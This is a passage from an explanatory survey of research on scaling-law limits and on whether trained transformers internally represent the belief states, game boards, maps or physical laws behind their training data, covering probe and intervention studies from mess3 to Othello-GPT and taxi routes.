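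Pandey reports no independent replication and only preliminary runs on real code, and he acknowledges that the results don't yet show how other real datasets scale. Hoffmann and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that optimal model size grew with compute as $C^{0.53}$ for code and $C^{0.50}$ for web text. Code is easier to compress, so the difference is in the direction Pandey would predict, but Hoffmann and colleagues considered it small enough to call their results independent of the dataset. Videau and colleagues found a larger difference between two collections of runs. As compute grew, the best number of tokens per parameter fell in the Farseer runs and rose in their own, but the two collections may also differ in architecture.

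### A gradual approach without a visible threshold

If predicting a source requires only a fixed amount of structure, a large enough network can contain all of it, and extra parameters then stop helping. The source with no two 0s in a row soon reaches this point. The scaling laws for text have no such point. With the 2022 constants, the parameter term falls from 0.074 nats at 100 billion parameters to 0.034 at a trillion, and reaches 0.01 at about 36 trillion. As *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes, the formula approaches $E$ only asymptotically.

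This gradual decline doesn't prove that text has unlimited structure. Suppose Michaud and colleagues' list of skills ended after a million. A network with room for $n$ of them would then have a loss above the true entropy proportional to

$$n^{-a} - 1{,}000{,}000^{-a}.$$

Until $n$ reached a million, this would look exactly like the usual power law with a slightly lower floor. The fitted $E$ would be below the true entropy, and the loss would stop falling at a size that could not be predicted from the earlier runs. Individual skills can also improve suddenly while the overall curve stays smooth, because the curve averages over many skills.

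Developers also could not easily recognise a match from the loss alone. The two estimates of $E$ for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than the parameter term of a model with 100 billion parameters. A model whose loss seems to have reached $E$ under one fit may still have room to improve under the other.

Even a clear threshold in $N$ wouldn't establish the minimum information a predictor needs. The formula describes the loss that ordinary training reaches at each size, and a better training method might reach the same loss with fewer parameters. The formula also uses the number of parameters rather than the number of bits they store, and Qiu and colleagues found that larger models can have shorter descriptions than smaller models with the same loss.

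## Whether trained networks contain the structure of their source

Two networks with the same loss predict equally well but may have learned different things about their source. The theory of causal states specifies what an optimal predictor must remember if it reads each symbol only once. A transformer can access every earlier symbol in its context, so it could predict well without forming these states. Some researchers have therefore looked for the states inside trained networks, and others have tested whether networks behave as if they had them.

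### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe estimates some quantity $b$, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from the activations $a$ with the formula

$$b \approx Wa + c.$$

Researchers choose $W$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error on some inputs, then test the probe on others. They often report $R^2$, the share of the variation in $b$ that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

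A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe can combine thousands of activations, so it may assemble a quantity that the network never computes. The network may also store the information in a form that a linear formula can't extract, so a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers alter the activations so that the probe gives a different value, then check whether the predictions change as expected. If they do, the altered part of the activations affects the output. But the alteration may also have changed something else closely tied to the probed quantity.

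### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on mess3, one of the small generators whose belief states form an uncountable set. Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 85% and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

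An observer who has seen no symbols gives each hidden state a probability of one third. After an A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they become 35.5%, 59.3% and 5.2%. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the observer's three probabilities. The probe's estimates closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe placed every input at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

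For mess3, however, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state through a linear formula. The network has to compute those probabilities anyway, so this result alone doesn't show that it tracks anything more.

A second source gave a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the predictor needs it to work out the third. An observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

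A probe that used all the layers together recovered these belief states, although no single layer contained them in linear form. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between the belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95) much better than the distances between next-bit probabilities (0.31). The network therefore kept information about later bits that it didn't need to predict the next one.

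Perfect prediction doesn't require this linear form, since Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked parameters that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They didn't intervene on the activations or test how the trained network computes these belief states.

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 similar transformers on mess3 for ten times as long. The prediction error and the probe's error both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. In a single run ten times longer still, the probe's error eventually rose, then began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact belief states, so the network may have been settling on a nearby approximation it could compute.

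### Finding the state without stepping through the sequence

An exact belief update starts from the previous belief, so it seems to require one step for each symbol, but a transformer processes all the symbols in parallel and has only a few layers. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a transformer trained on mess3 handles belief updates without a separate step for each symbol.

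They found that the attention layer adds a separate correction for each letter, as if that letter were the only one the network had seen:

$$P(S) + \sum_s \big[P(S \mid z_s) - P(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. Older letters get smaller corrections, because the source may have changed state since it emitted them. For the version of mess3 in the 2024 experiment, each step back shrinks the correction by 15%.

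After the letters A and B, this formula gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14 for the three hidden states, while the exact probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Since one value is negative, the sums can't be probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after the attention layer formed a fractal that matched their theory of these sums and clearly differed from the true belief geometry. The feed-forward layer then transformed it into something close to the true geometry.

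*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies the same problem for finite automata, machines whose next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. For the even process, which emits 1s in pairs, an automaton tracks its place in a pair by flipping a bit after every 1 and resetting it after every 0. A transformer can instead find the most recent 0, count the symbols since then and check whether the count is odd. This takes a few parallel operations, however long the sequence is.

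A more general shortcut treats each symbol as a table that lists where it sends each state. Combining the tables of two neighbouring symbols gives a table for the pair, and combining two of those gives a table for four symbols. Ten rounds of this are enough for 1,024 symbols. Some automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Their construction uses Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks an automaton into simpler components. The researchers also found that ordinary training produces shortcuts.

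A correct shortcut gives the same state as stepping through the sequence, so a network that uses one can still track its source perfectly. But training only requires the shortcut to work on the training data. If a network has memorized which counts up to 50 are odd, we shouldn't expect it to be right about 51.

### Sources made of several parts

In 2024, Shai and colleagues thought that a network with the lowest possible loss would need at least as many activation dimensions as there are states in the smallest generator of its data. A board game or a language has far more states than a network has dimensions. Their later experiments showed that a network can need far fewer dimensions if the source consists of separate parts.

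Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token at each step. The network received only these combined tokens. Because the processes are independent, an observer can describe its beliefs about them with two numbers per process, or ten in total. A joint belief about all the combinations takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers but contains no more information.

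After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The result was similar for a network with 480 dimensions, which was more than enough for a joint representation.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. With this noise, keeping a separate belief about each process loses information, because a token that is very unlikely for one process is probably noise and should count for less as evidence about the other four. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training, whatever the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. A network can therefore have a simpler structure than its source for part of its training.

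In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), the parts are agents that respond to one another's outputs. With five agents, separate beliefs take 40 dimensions and a joint belief takes 59,048. The networks' activations closely followed the prediction for separate beliefs.

Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened in a network trained on two agents, replacing its belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those the new belief implied. The intervention didn't work for every process they tried.

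Separate beliefs can also stop being enough when part of the source is hidden from the network. In one example, hiding one agent's outputs raised the dimension of the ideal belief from 8 to about 22. The trained networks needed 27 dimensions on average with those outputs hidden, compared with 16 when nothing was hidden.

### Language models reading an unfamiliar source

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov sources. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 small sources, most designed for the study. The model had to infer from the letters both how the source behaved and which state it was in.

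Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. For every combination of model and source family, linear probes at the best layer recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In most cases, a simple formula applied to the activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did, so the models contained information that they didn't fully use.

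These probe scores do not by themselves show that the models track the hidden states, because a record of the most recent letters is enough to work out much of the belief state, even if the model never does so. The models also received sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before. For most types of source, the activations still gave high scores for beliefs calculated from the most recent letters. Activations from the real sources scored higher in most cases, which is better evidence that the models track the hidden states.

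Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief states at the last ten positions with others. In the later layers, this shifted the predictions towards those the new beliefs implied, but random beliefs had no such effect. Because changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, further tests altered the belief while keeping those probabilities fixed. The change carried through to later layers, but it remains unclear whether this extra information affects predictions of later letters.

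The true hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so researchers have no known belief states to fit a probe to. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead searches a pretrained language model for groups of features arranged like a triangle of beliefs or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a causal intervention test, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

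### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, could still recover the contents of the squares from its activations with high accuracy. Altering the activations to represent a different board also changed the predicted moves.

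*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board from the network with high accuracy when the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty". The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Earlier linear probes used black and white as labels and did badly, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. They did badly because a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, and a linear formula can't make that switch. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an intervention in which researchers pushed the representation of an empty square towards "mine", and the network predicted moves as if a disc were there.

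The Othello board is easier to represent than a belief about mess3, because the moves determine it with certainty. Each square can therefore be described separately without losing information. With three possible contents, each square takes two dimensions, so all 64 take 128, and Othello-GPT's activations have 512. A belief over every possible board would take an astronomical number of dimensions.

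Researchers disagree about how the network computes the board state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board state and then uses it to find the legal moves. The alternative is that the network has many narrow rules, each of which determines what is on a square for some patterns of earlier moves. A probe can combine the results of these rules into a board state, so a high probe score fits both accounts.

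A network that had learned a collection of narrow rules for turning over discs, rather than one general rule, would fail in unusual positions where none of its rules applied. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board state even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer. That network can't be replaying the game move by move, because one layer can't perform dozens of successive updates. It must be using a shortcut, but this result doesn't show how general the shortcut is.

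*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to avoid weaknesses in the earlier probing. The researchers regard their results as more direct evidence that such models learn the Othello board.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of why good next-step predictions can be misleading. In the example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until every column is full. A predictor that always gives the seven columns equal probability, without tracking the board, proposes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

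Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is valid after only one of the sequences, the network should allow it after that sequence and not after the other. The tests sample states uniformly, so a state that is rare in the data counts as much as a common one.

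"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes indicated that their activations encoded the taxi's current location. But a map reconstructed from a network's routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Forcing the networks to take detours also made them much worse at planning routes.

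Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the true map if it allows exactly the valid next steps after every possible sequence. The taxi networks did not recover the map, so they must make errors somewhere, and an average over typical rides hides most of them. A network that chose a valid turn 99.9% of the time would still make an invalid turn on about one in ten routes of 100 turns. A detour can also take a network into situations it rarely encountered in training.

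This is compatible with the theorem that agents competent at many long goals contain a world model, since a network that fails after detours lacks that competence.

### Planetary orbits without the force law

Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems had learned a law like Newton's or only how to predict orbits. The transformer accurately predicted orbits in systems that were not in its training data.

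The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions were poor. The simple formulas they found to match its output did not resemble Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems.

They also used a more general test called an inductive bias probe. For a source with a finite number of states, they gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on a few labelled sequences, then repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the state, it should give new sequences the same label when they lead to the same state, and often different labels when they lead to different states. For orbits, they used a continuous version in which the state consists of relative positions, velocities and masses. The network generalised poorly by this measure as well.

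Networks trained on Othello also did poorly. They tended to treat different boards as the same if the boards had the same legal moves. This fits the idea that a network learns mainly what the next prediction requires. The test has some practical value, since networks that did better on it adapted better to new tasks that depended on the state.

The planets in the simulation don't affect one another, so each follows an ellipse. A predictor that has identified the ellipse and the planet's place on it can forecast the orbit without calculating a force, which makes the missing force law less surprising. The size of the force also depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. An optimal predictor of positions therefore needs little information about that mass, although the positions alone do determine the direction of the force.

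### Why the results differ

The transformers trained on mess3 had a much easier task than the taxi networks. There are only 59,049 possible sequences of ten letters, and the 2024 experiment trained on 64 million, an average of about a thousand for each. A network that confused two belief states with different forecasts would have had a higher loss. No set of taxi rides covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible routes, so a network can confuse two intersections after an unusual route with almost no increase in its loss.

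More varied data should reduce this problem. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also compared Othello networks trained on synthetic and championship games. The network trained on synthetic games was much better at recognising when different sequences of moves led to the same board. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games has fewer chances to learn how the board changes in unusual positions.

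An exact predictor would also pass the 2024 tests, which compare the continuations a network allows, but it could still fail the 2025 fine-tuning test. If its activations recorded how it had reached a state as well as the state itself, fine-tuning might pick up on that history instead of the state. An optimal predictor has to merge pasts with the same future only if it must also use as little memory as possible, and a transformer stores information about every earlier token anyway. The taxi results are therefore stronger evidence of faulty prediction than the fine-tuning results.

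The orbit experiment also tested for a rule, while the mess3 experiments tested only for the current belief. Nobody tested whether a mess3 network could apply the source's transition probabilities to a new task. Conversely, a linear probe might well have found the planets' positions and velocities in the orbit network. The two findings don't contradict each other, but only a network that had learned the rule in a reusable form would pass both kinds of test.

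Changing the training objective might make networks merge equivalent pasts. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. A hidden state that is sufficient for both predictions must contain enough information to predict the entire future, as a causal state does, so this training favors gathering that information into one compact state.
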